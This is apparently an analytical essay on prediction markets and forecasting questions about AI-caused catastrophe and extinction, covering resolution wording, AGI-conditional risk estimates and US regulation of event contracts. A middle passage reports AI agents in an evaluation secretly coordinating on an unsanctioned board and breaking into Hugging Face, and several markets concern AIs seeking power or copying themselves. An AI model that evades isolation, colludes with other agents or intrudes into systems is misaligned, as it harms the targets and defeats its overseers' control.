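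The slow decline escapes all the population questions. Suppose the population of 8.2 billion shrinks by just under 10% every five years until 2100, which is about fifteen such periods. The number left is

8.2 billion × 0.9^15 ≈ 1.7 billion.

The population would have fallen by nearly four fifths without a single catastrophe in Besiroglu's sense. The decline would not count as near-extinction either, because 25 years at that rate removes 41% of people and the threshold is 95%. The population would take almost 700 years to fall to 5,000. Someone who expects AI to reduce the population gradually should therefore answer NO on all these questions, however bad they expect the future to be.

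Markets on smaller disasters differ on whether harm can be added up over time. scrooge mcduck counts deaths over several months together if the same AI problem caused them. On Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, deaths from unrelated AI systems count together if they occur within 365 days. A trader on another Manifold market asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over months or years would be enough, or whether an AI had to blow up an office building.

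These rules can be tested on a small real case. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. Nobody with authority had ordered it, so scrooge mcduck's exception for obedience doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the Metaculus rule on malfunctions applies, because one could blame OpenAI for failing to isolate or monitor its agents.

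Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is closer to this scale, with a threshold of $100 million in damage during 2026. It defines loss of control as an AI operating in ways its developers didn't intend, evading human oversight or behaving autonomously in harmful ways. The break-in fits that definition well, but to qualify, its damage would have to be quantified, meet the threshold and be attributed directly to the agents. In May, two months before the break-in, 26 traders had put the chance of a qualifying incident at 25%.

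### How wording moves the number

Questions about smaller disasters may help forecasters estimate the risk of larger ones. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to rate how much the answers to various questions would shift their estimates of extinction risk. They gave the highest average rating to a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, although one forecaster's unusually high rating accounts for much of this result. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

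The table sets out forecasts for several disasters short of a 10% fall in population.

| Harm | Deadline | Does human misuse count? | Forecast | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion (Metaculus) | Before 2032 | No | 80% | 141 | October 2025 |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion (Manifold) | End of 2030 | Not if the AI is only a tool | 71% | 71 | October 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion (Metaculus) | Before 2032 | No | 40% | 41 | October 2025 |
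| 10 million deaths (Manifold) | Before 2040 | Not if the AI obeyed an authorised human | 18% | 9 | April 2025 |
| 5% of humans within three months (Manifold) | Before 2030 | Unclear | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |
| 1 million deaths from a rogue AI (Manifold) | Before 2030 | No | 3% | 8 | February 2026 |

The last two rows are in the wrong order if both count deaths from AI in the same sense, since 5% of humanity is about 410 million people. But the rogue-AI market is narrower, because its creator excludes war, AI used as a tool, and any danger that the operators knew about and ignored. It also has a later date and a different, small group of traders, so the two-point gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

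The gap is larger between the rogue-AI market and the Manifold market that includes misuse, where traders in 2025 gave a 32% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. That is more than ten times the 3% chance given for a million deaths from a rogue AI. Misuse probably explains part of the gap, but the $100 billion alternative may explain more. The two thresholds work out to only $100,000 per death, compared with $10 million per death in the Metaculus question about 100 deaths or $1 billion. A disaster that kills far fewer than a million people could easily do $100 billion in damage, so the 32% is mainly a forecast of financial damage.

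Markets with a dollar threshold also depend on which financial losses count. Technology shares lost around $1 trillion in value in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model attracted worldwide attention. The million-death market did not explicitly exclude such a loss, and neither did a Manifold market on a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage before 2070, then at 44%. Their creators presumably meant more direct harm. The creator of Manifold's market on $1 billion in losses does exclude a fall in a company's share price after damage to its reputation.

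Probabilities in small markets can also be inconsistent when the wording is identical apart from the death toll. In 2025, scrooge mcduck's series showed a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000, even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Unlike with the extinction markets, a trader could have profited from this mismatch whatever happened. But a guaranteed gain of about 1% over several years gave people little reason to trade, and each market had fewer than 15 traders.

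Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* covers harm within a three-day period by 2027. In December 2025 its prices gave a 10% chance of at least 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, far below the earlier 56% for a comparable outcome, 10,000 deaths before 2029. The earlier deadline and the three-day limit both lower the figure, as does the requirement that the AI be the primary cause, meaning legally or morally at fault. Manifold would count the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed and no human reviewed. The market had only three traders, though, so the 10% may reflect their individual views more than the rules.

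The same market showed an expected toll equivalent to 142,000 deaths, although traders gave a 64% chance to a toll of fewer than 100. Nearly all of the 142,000 came from the 5% chance they gave to the highest category, which has no upper limit. The site must assume an average toll for that category, and the 142,000 figure implies an average of about 2.7 million deaths or $2.7 trillion.

Forecasts also changed on questions with more forecasters. On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, the forecast for 100 deaths or $1 billion rose from 75% in January 2025, with 135 forecasters, to 80% that October. Metaculus' forecast for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion rose from 25% in December 2024, with 36 forecasters, to 40% in October 2025, with 41. On Manifold's market with the lower thresholds, the price for an incident by the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25% over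 roughly the same period, while the price for 2030 stayed at 71%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent estimates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by the end of 2031. For the experts, this implies roughly a 16% chance of such an event by then, far below Manifold's 71% for 2030.

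The panel's death threshold is lower than Manifold's, at 50 deaths instead of 100, but its damage threshold is a hundred times higher. The two forecasts are consistent if traders mainly expect a costly accident with few deaths, such as a failure in a financial or computer network. The traders may also disagree with the experts.

A study of 272 experts, reported in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), uses a still broader definition. It counts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and put dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%. Neither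 figure is comparable with a forecast of mass death, because intangible damage to society is enough to count as a catastrophe.

A trader on a Manifold market about the first real AI safety incident said they would gladly have bet the price down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and the outcome hadn't depended on the judgment of the market's author. A commenter replied that a Tesla had already driven itself into a truck, which was arguably such an incident.

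Forecasters would still disagree somewhat even if the question were worded perfectly. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the risk from several possible precursors of an existential catastrophe, including AI. The six estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%, and the group combined them into 9.7%. One forecaster reasoned that superintelligence had about a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and would then have a 70% chance of causing a million deaths, which gives 28%. Another wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

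### Who would decide after a disaster

Metaculus administrators or Manifold creators would rely on other people's investigations to resolve these questions, and question writers differ on whose findings to accept.

Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* resolves according to a consensus of authoritative sources, including scientific papers and AI safety reports, or N/A if there is no consensus. Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* is stricter. A confession must be backed by forensic evidence and confirmed by at least three reputable news outlets, although an official inquiry can also decide the question. The creator may wait up to 12 months after the incident for evidence.

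Under one of McCaslin and colleagues' questions, a statement by a current or former official is enough to establish that a government's own AI caused a malfunction in its nuclear weapons system. Officials might have strong reasons to stay silent, or to blame a machine for a human decision. For harm by large companies, the FRI team instead proposed an expert panel to judge whether the damage would have happened without the company's AI.

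Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe may become harder as AI spreads. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel, forecasters who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. A literal "but for" test favours the first group's view, because it counts any disaster that would not have happened without an AI system, even if the system was not much to blame.

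Some disputes over whether AI caused a catastrophe might have no answer. If nobody could establish whether terrorists had used AI to design a virus, Metaculus could mark the question Ambiguous. If everyone knew how they had used it, but the question's wording didn't make clear whether AI counted as the principal cause, annulling the question would fit better. Manifold could resolve the market N/A in either case.

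The best forecast can depend considerably on how administrators treat disputed cases. Imagine 100 possible catastrophes. AI clearly causes 20, something else clearly causes 60, and the cause of the other 20 is disputed. On the Ragnarök question about AI's share, a forecaster should answer 20% if administrators would resolve the disputed cases NO, 40% if they would resolve them YES, and 25% if they would cancel them, because only 80 cases would then count.

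Metaculus can deal with some of these problems in a review before forecasting begins. Users comment and vote on proposed questions, and administrators reject those with heavily negative votes by default. One proposed question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause*, had thresholds from 100 to a million deaths. Some forecasters have proposed resolution councils, panels that would make a subjective judgement where no other source could. Forecasters would then at least know in advance whose judgement they were predicting.

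Metaculus has resolved questions about AI's part in smaller disasters, but without having to settle a hard case. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required that people widely attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) was looser, requiring only that an attack use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "in some important way". Both resolved NO, as nearly all forecasters had expected.

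## Questions that tie extinction to the arrival of AGI

An overall forecast of AI-caused extinction combines a belief about when AI will become capable enough to kill everyone with a belief about what will happen then. Two Metaculus questions and a Manifold market are meant to isolate the second belief. Users estimate the risk of extinction on the assumption that AI has already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or has surpassed it. In 2025, their estimates ranged from 2% to 50%.

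The 50% comes from Metaculus question 12840, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). *Forecasting thread*, an online discussion that a forecaster opened in September 2022 about how the risk from AI depends on when AGI arrives, had led to the question by October. Users forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AGI separately for each of five arrival periods. People might survive such a catastrophe. The question stays open until 2125.

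| AGI arrives in | Risk, early 2025 | Risk, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 29% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 12% | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 8% | 15% |

The remaining period ended in December 2024 without AGI. Metaculus doesn't show how many forecasters contributed to these figures. The last figure nearly doubled within a year, though nobody can have learned much about the 2060s in that time, which suggests that it comes from only a few forecasters.

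Question 26244, which will_aldred opened on Metaculus in July 2024, is narrower. Forecasters estimate the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The median was 1% at one point around the start of 2025 and 7% at another. It was 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, and 1% in October 2026, with 168. When forecasters disagree widely, a few new forecasts can move the median a long way, so a swing between 1% and 7% doesn't necessarily mean that many people changed their minds.

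### The test for AGI

Both questions use a third, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), to determine when AGI has arrived. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the rules. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to identify it as an AI, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, and do well on a set of programming problems.

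A system might do all this without being able to threaten anyone. In April 2026 the price on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* was 76%, though only seven people had traded. The market's resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable using the term "AGI" for the system that passes.

The model car could also delay a pass until well after AI has become dangerous. In October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for a weaker form of AGI and November 2030 for the first general AI system. The median forecast for the first superintelligence was 28 months after weak AGI, which would be January 2030. Adding medians this way isn't strictly valid, but superintelligence could plausibly come before any AI passes the full test. The five years in question 26244 would then begin after the most dangerous moment. If an AI killed everyone before anyone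 had tested it on the model car, it would not count as AGI under the rules.

Another difficulty is that Metaculus has scheduled question 26244 to resolve on 1 January 2036, which leaves a full five years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. The chance of that is about half, according to the October 2026 forecast. If AGI arrives later, Metaculus would presumably have to postpone the resolution.

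### Extinction given superintelligence by 2030

The Manifold market assumes superintelligence by 2030 instead of AGI. In 2025, its price implied a 32% chance that humanity would go extinct as a result. Like Yudkowsky's market, it ends before the date it refers to.

The 32% is easier to judge next to the chance of superintelligence itself. On Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?*, where ASI means an AI that surpasses human performance in virtually every domain, 63 traders put the probability at 33% in April 2025. Multiplying the two gives

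0.33 × 0.32 ≈ 0.106,

or roughly an 11% chance that superintelligence arrives by about 2030 and leads to extinction. Yudkowsky's market stood at 13% that year and Randall's at 5%, so the conditional price is consistent with what Manifold users were saying elsewhere, and closer to the market that shares its design.

Of two Manifold markets, the one with the later deadline showed the higher risk, whereas on Metaculus the risk falls as the arrival date gets later. The later Manifold market, "Doom if AGI by 2040?", was listed as related to *What will be the median pdoom of AI* and was at 45% in December 2025. But the two Manifold prices are weak evidence about the effect of the date, because "doom" is a vaguer outcome than extinction and AGI is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

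### Turning question 12840 into one figure

The law of total probability combines forecasts for separate periods into one. If X is an existential catastrophe caused by AGI, and A₁ to A₄ are the events that AGI arrives in each of the four remaining periods, then

P(X) = P(A₁) × P(X given A₁) + … + P(A₄) × P(X given A₄).

If AGI never arrives, it can't cause a catastrophe, so that possibility adds nothing to the total risk. Arrival after 2099 would add a little, but Metaculus has no forecast of the risk in that case.

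Suppose the chances of arrival in the four periods are 40%, 30%, 15% and 10%. With the risks from early 2025, the total is

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.15 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.313,

or about 31%. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the years before 2030.

Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system was April 2030 as of February 2025, February 2033 as of June 2026 and November 2030 as of October 2026, by which time 1,900 people had forecast. The weights below come from interpolating between the median and quartiles on each date, with an allowance for very late arrivals.

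| Arrival forecast | 2025–2029 | 2030s | 2040–2059 | 2060–2099 | Later or never | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative weights | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| February 2025 | 48% | 30% | 13% | 5% | 4% | 35% |
| June 2026 | 30% | 41% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 30% |
| October 2026 | 42% | 39% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 34% |

(The top two rows use the risks from early 2025 and the others use those from November 2025.)

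The latest result, 34%, doesn't depend much on the interpolation. In October 2026 the forecast for AGI's arrival had a lower quartile of March 2028, a median of November 2030 and an upper quartile of October 2036. So between 25% and 50% of the probability falls before 2030, and at least 75% before 2040. However the probability is distributed between those points, the result lies between 26.5% and 39%. A larger source of uncertainty is that the risk estimates were almost a year older than the arrival forecast.

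As with the Ragnarök chain, the formula is exact only for one person's probabilities. The forecaster who opened the 2022 discussion calculated the full sum, using arrival chances of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38% for the five periods and corresponding risks of 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. The result, 50.45%, is higher than any of the totals above, although this forecaster gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving before 2030.

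### Why question 26244 gives a much lower answer

The 31% is over fifteen times the 2% that question 26244 showed in October 2025, and the latest figures, 34% and 1%, are even further apart. But the 31% is between four and five times the 7% of early 2025, when the risks behind the 31% were current. Part of the gap is justified because the questions differ in two large ways.

One factor is the five-year time limit, which would end in November 2035 if AGI arrives in November 2030. By rough interpolation from the Metaculus dates for the last death in an AI-caused extinction, only about 30% of the risk comes before then. Applying that share to 34% leaves about 10%.

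The outcome is also narrower, because Question 12840 includes catastrophes that people survive. Nobody has published how its forecasters divide the risk between those catastrophes and extinction. If extinction made up half the risk, the 10% would drop to 5%.

That is still five times the October 2026 answer, and the rest of the gap probably comes from who forecasts and how Metaculus combines their forecasts. The mean of 13.2% in early 2025 was well above 5%, so a large minority on question 26244 held views at least as pessimistic as those on 12840, but the median does not reflect them. On question 12840 the pessimists seem to set the median, at least for early arrival, perhaps because sceptics skip it, as they may skip the later Ragnarök questions. The payout problem may also contribute, because points in 2036 are worth more to a forecaster than points in 2100, which gives her slightly more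 reason to enter a low number.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) had a median forecast of 8.84 billion from 28 people in October 2024, with a 3% chance of fewer than 5 billion. Two years later, the median from 41 forecasters was 8.79 billion, and the middle half of the probability ran from 8.4 to 9.28 billion. Most of these forecasters expect the population to be about what it would have been without AGI. It isn't clear whether the 3% includes extinction, because Metaculus introduced this and related questions to describe the world after AGI, assuming humans are still around.

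### Is later AGI safer?

On question 12840, the forecast risk if AGI arrives in the late 2020s is more than three times the risk if it arrives after 2060. This seems to suggest that delay would help. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines the argument that delay would give people longer to learn how to control such systems before anyone builds one. But delay would also postpone any protection from other dangers that a superintelligent AI under human control might provide.

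The forecaster behind the 2022 discussion thought that the date of AGI's arrival mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". More time would help technical work and let the field of AI safety grow, though on some assumptions it might leave researchers less time to study very powerful systems. Delay would not obviously help developers coordinate. The companies leading the race at a later date might care less about safety than today's leaders, but there would probably have been more warning incidents by then. The forecaster's estimate of the risk fell from 60% for arrival in the late 2020s to 45% for arrival after 2060, a much gentler decline than on Metaculus.

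Others think the risk depends more strongly on when superintelligence arrives. One forum commenter put the chance of extinction at 80% if developers build superintelligence with anything like current techniques, but could see a good argument for less than 25% if superintelligence is 30 years away.

The alternative explanation is that people who expect AGI soon also expect disaster. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and puts the risk at 60%, another expects it after 2060 and puts the risk at 4%, and neither thinks the date affects the risk. If each forecasts only for the period they consider likely, Metaculus will show a risk that falls from 60% to 4% as the AGI date gets later.

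In interviews by McCaslin and colleagues, experts who saw more risk from AI generally seemed to expect faster progress, though the interviewers didn't collect AGI dates directly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another FRI project, which brought together worried experts and sceptical forecasters. One of the main disagreements behind their different risk estimates was how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities in all relevant domains.

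Individual users' forecasts would distinguish the two explanations. If the same people forecast on every period and each gives a lower risk for later periods, forecasters associate later arrival with lower risk. If each person's estimate is roughly constant across periods but the early periods attract more pessimists, the slope comes from differences in who answered. Each user's forecast for the arrival of AGI would make the test more precise. Metaculus holds these data but publishes only the combined figures.

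The study by McCaslin and colleagues has a few answers of the right kind. Its participants estimated the chance that AI would cut humanity below 5,000 people by 2100, then estimated it again on the assumption that machines match human intelligence before 2040. For eight superforecasters the assumption made no difference on average. For four worried experts it multiplied the risk by 1.4. The experts gave parity by 2040 a 60% chance, so their risk without it must be roughly

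(1 − 0.60 × 1.4) / 0.40 = 0.4

times their overall estimate. Early arrival is then three and a half times as dangerous as late or no arrival. Part of that difference is due to the deadline, because an AI that arrives in 2090 has only ten years in which to kill everyone. Still, it comes from comparing each expert's answers with her own, so the mix of people can't explain it. Four experts are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that some of the slope on Metaculus would survive the test, at least among people who are already worried.

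### Warning signs and causes

The same study arranged intelligence parity and other events in "conditional trees", diagrams that show how the risk changes depending on whether each event happens. The superforecasters started from an average risk of 0.25% and the experts from 16.8%. The table gives each event's average forecast probability and the factor by which the event would multiply the risk.

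| Event | Superforecasters' probability | Risk multiplied by | Experts' probability | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an AI that sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
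| By 2070, there is no AGI that experts consider aligned | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

"Aligned" means the AI reliably does what people intend. Only five or six experts considered each event. The 13.4 figure depends heavily on one superforecaster, who gave that event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* requires only that a system that cost at least $5 million does something like open a bank account on its own initiative, hack a computer or try to copy itself, and that developers then try to disable it. In May 2025, eight traders put the chance at 66%.

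Manifold also has a version of the tree, the two-person market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In May 2026 its prices implied a 45% risk if developers shut down such an AI and a 13% risk if they don't. They also implied a 13% risk if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years until 2030, and a 5% risk if it doesn't. The overall risk has to lie between the two conditional risks in each pair, so it must be at least 13% based on the shutdown prices and at most 13% based on the revenue prices. Both can hold only if the overall risk is exactly 13% and the probability of a shutdown is zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 66%.

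These multipliers can't be read as causal effects, however large and careful the group of forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues allowed links that weren't causal and didn't investigate which ones were. For example, shutting down an AI that seeks power presumably makes people safer, but the forecasters' estimates go up because the shutdown would be evidence that developers are building such systems. The multiplier of 2.4 is therefore not a reason for a regulator to leave such an AI running.

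Superforecasters think extinction is less likely if there is no aligned AGI by 2070, while experts think it is more likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this condition to mean there would be no AGI at all. The experts presumably pictured an unaligned AGI.

Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* uses a climate treaty to illustrate the general problem. Two people bet on whether emissions will rise, and cancel the bet if the treaty doesn't become law. If the odds settle at nine to one in favor of a rise, the implied chance of rising emissions given the treaty is 90%. That chance could be higher than the chance without a treaty even if the treaty reduces emissions, for instance because governments sign only when emissions are already climbing. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* expresses the distinction in standard notation.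 P(X given T) is the probability of X in the futures where T happens, while P(X given do(T)) is the probability of X if somebody makes T happen. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* raises the same objection to using markets to decide whether Tesla should fire Elon Musk.

The falling risk on question 12840 could arise in this way too, even if every forecaster's own estimates fall with the date. Imagine that a forecaster considers two theories equally likely. On one, AGI is easy to build and hard to control, so it has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. On the other, AGI is harder to build and easier to control, and the two chances are 20% and 10%. By her own reckoning, the risk is

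(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.475

if AGI arrives before 2030, and about 27% if it arrives later. Those figures are close to the 50% and 28% on Metaculus, yet on neither theory does the date itself make any difference. If a worldwide ban held AGI back until 2040, she would put the risk at 35%, the same as without the ban. No question on Metaculus or Manifold has asked forecasters for that number, though anyone who wants to use these forecasts to argue for a delay would need it.

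## Why real-money exchanges list no market on AI-caused extinction

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to list a contract on AI killing all or a large share of humanity, though they list so many contracts that an obscure one could go unnoticed. US-registered exchanges added an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

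The AI contracts that traders can buy tend to be about business. In 2026 Polymarket listed one on whether the AI company Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the price fell from 90% to 76% after the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk", then recovered to 83%. Kalshi's chief executive wants to open a futures market in what a headline in Fortune's *Polymarket* coverage of August 2026 calls "AI's most precious resource", presumably computing power. These prices don't measure the risk of extinction, because a company could keep a high valuation right up until its AI caused a catastrophe.

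A distant deadline doesn't by itself keep a contract off an exchange. According to *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi's listings, Kalshi opened a contract in June 2026 on whether Ursula von der Leyen will be NATO's next Secretary General, with a closing date in January 2099. But that contract will settle as soon as NATO appoints somebody. An extinction contract would stay open until its deadline unless humanity died out, in which case nobody would be left to collect on YES.

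### What US law forbids

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives, puts registered exchanges under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Since 2000, an exchange has been able to certify that a new contract is lawful and list it without the CFTC's prior approval. In 2010 Congress allowed the CFTC to ban event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the CFTC has specified.

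Neither AI nor extinction is on that list. The CFTC's Rule 40.11, from 2011, is stricter than the statute. As worded, it prohibits any contract that involves, relates to or references a listed activity, whether or not the contract harms the public interest. Lawyers dispute whether Congress gave the CFTC the power to impose such a ban. When the CFTC blocked election contracts, it examined the public interest anyway.

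In 2023 the CFTC stopped Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, arguing that trading them amounted to gaming and to a form of betting that many states prohibit. A federal court overturned the decision in 2024, holding that the event behind a contract must itself involve an activity listed in the law, and that an election is not a game. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025. On the court's reading, the CFTC could ban a contract on human extinction only if extinction would come about through a listed activity, such as war.

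*Game Plan or Game Changer*, a briefing by the law firm Katten, reports that in March 2026 CFTC staff reminded exchanges of the agency's power over contracts on assassination, war and terrorism. Three months later, the CFTC proposed a replacement for Rule 40.11 in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), with public comment open until 27 July. The new rule would end the blanket prohibition and have the CFTC review each contract on its particular terms. Contracts on war, terrorism or assassination would still be "highly likely" to fail that review. The definitions are broad enough that a single military strike counts as war and a politically motivated cyberattack can count as terrorism.

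The proposal's treatment of neutrally worded contracts matters most for an AI contract. If an act of war, terrorism or assassination is one of several ways a contract could pay out, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving that activity unless the terms exclude it. Its example is a contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date, which involves assassination because an assassin could remove him. An exchange could avoid this by limiting the contract to electoral defeat, resignation, natural death and other peaceful exits.

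"Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100?" would fail this test as worded, because terrorists might release a pathogen that an AI had designed for them, or a faulty AI warning system might start a nuclear war. An exchange could try to avoid this problem by counting only an AI that kills everyone on its own initiative, without a war or human accomplices. That might not be terrorism under the CFTC's definition, which requires some coercion or intimidation and a link to political or social groups. Whether it would be "unlawful activity" is harder to say, because criminal law is written for people and companies. A carefully drafted contract might therefore be legal, but it would cover only some of the ways in which AI could cause extinction.

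The CFTC's reasons for disliking such contracts fit extinction poorly. It worries that a trader might commit violence in order to collect, but a trader who caused extinction would die too. The worry makes more sense for a contract on AI killing ten million people, because the trader could survive to collect. The CFTC is also concerned about inside information. In April 2026 it charged a US service member with using confidential knowledge of a military operation to trade contracts about Maduro on an unregistered platform. The regulator thinks people who learn of a planned attack should tell the authorities instead of trading on it, and one could say the same of an engineer who discovers that her company's AI is dangerous.

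### Exchanges that take legal risks

The law can't be the whole explanation, because exchanges have repeatedly tested it. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend trading. The exchange refused, and the CFTC never barred the contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency had not begun any reviews under Rule 40.11 under its current leadership as of June 2026. The proposed rule would also let a contract stay listed if the CFTC issued no order within the 90-day review period. An exchange that badly wanted an extinction market could have listed one and waited for the CFTC to respond.

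Exchanges have also listed contracts that a death could decide. In *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise*, Molly White criticises Kalshi and Polymarket for opening markets on Donald Trump leaving the presidency, which she regards as allowing bets on his death.

Public anger has stopped a market before. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political and military developments in the Middle East. Hanson, who later suggested the market in shelter tickets, helped design it. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market in terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began. The senators objected to people profiting from attacks, so evidence that the market would forecast well was unlikely to win them over. In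 2010 Congress included terrorism and assassination in the special rule's list.

A market on the end of humanity would attract similar headlines. A government agency had little to gain that would offset the bad publicity. An exchange can tolerate some criticism if a market earns enough in trading fees, but this one probably wouldn't.

### Too few people to trade with

Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that demand, more than regulation, limits what people can bet on. Savers have no reason to use prediction markets, because every gain is somebody else's loss and the exchange takes a fee, whereas shares and bonds tend to grow. Gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024, they had staked £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Professionals, whom the article calls sharps, come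 to win money from these two groups, so a market without savers or gamblers offers them little. A 1% edge in a billion-dollar market is worth $10 million to them, twice as much as a 10% edge in a $50 million market.

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, and Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) puts the volume on Polymarket and Kalshi at billions of dollars a month. But sports reportedly account for more than 85% of Kalshi's trading, as one would expect if gamblers want quick results on events they already follow. The boom in trading doesn't show that people would tie up money in a bet until 2100.

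Works in Progress concludes that liquid markets on many important subjects would need subsidies. A sponsor can subsidize a market by funding an automated market maker of the kind Manifold uses and letting it lose money to better-informed traders. For most subjects, this effectively pays for research. In an extinction market, a trader who discovered that the risk was higher than the price implied couldn't collect on a winning bet, so most of the sponsor's money would go to people who bet on survival.

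An exchange would also need somebody to settle the contract, and nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. Kalshi leaves the decision to a member of staff, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who lose some of it if they vote with the losing side. These people may have to interpret even simple wording afterwards. Another edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. If he got stuck in a lift for half an hour and missed an important meeting, they might have to decide whether he had been "prevented" from fulfilling his duties.

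Even if Congress repealed the special rule, all these commercial and practical obstacles would remain. Britain is a rough test, since bets on elections and most other events are legal there. In 2024, Works in Progress reported that the betting exchange Betfair had only a few dozen markets outside sport and rarely covered science or economics.

Repealing the US restrictions would matter more for contracts on smaller AI disasters than for one on extinction, which would have trouble finding traders anyway. A contract on AI killing 10,000 people by 2030 could pay its winners, and it might settle soon enough to interest them. But AI could obviously cause such a disaster through terrorism or war, so the proposed rule would probably cover the contract unless the exchange excluded deaths from those causes.

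### Interest rates as a substitute

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking for the same information in a market that already exists and is enormous. They argue that if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, long-term interest rates would be high. Their starting point is a standard equation in macroeconomics,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might be dead by then, and σ measures how much they dislike having their consumption rise or fall over time.

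People who expect to die soon or to be far richer next year have little reason to save. They lend less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

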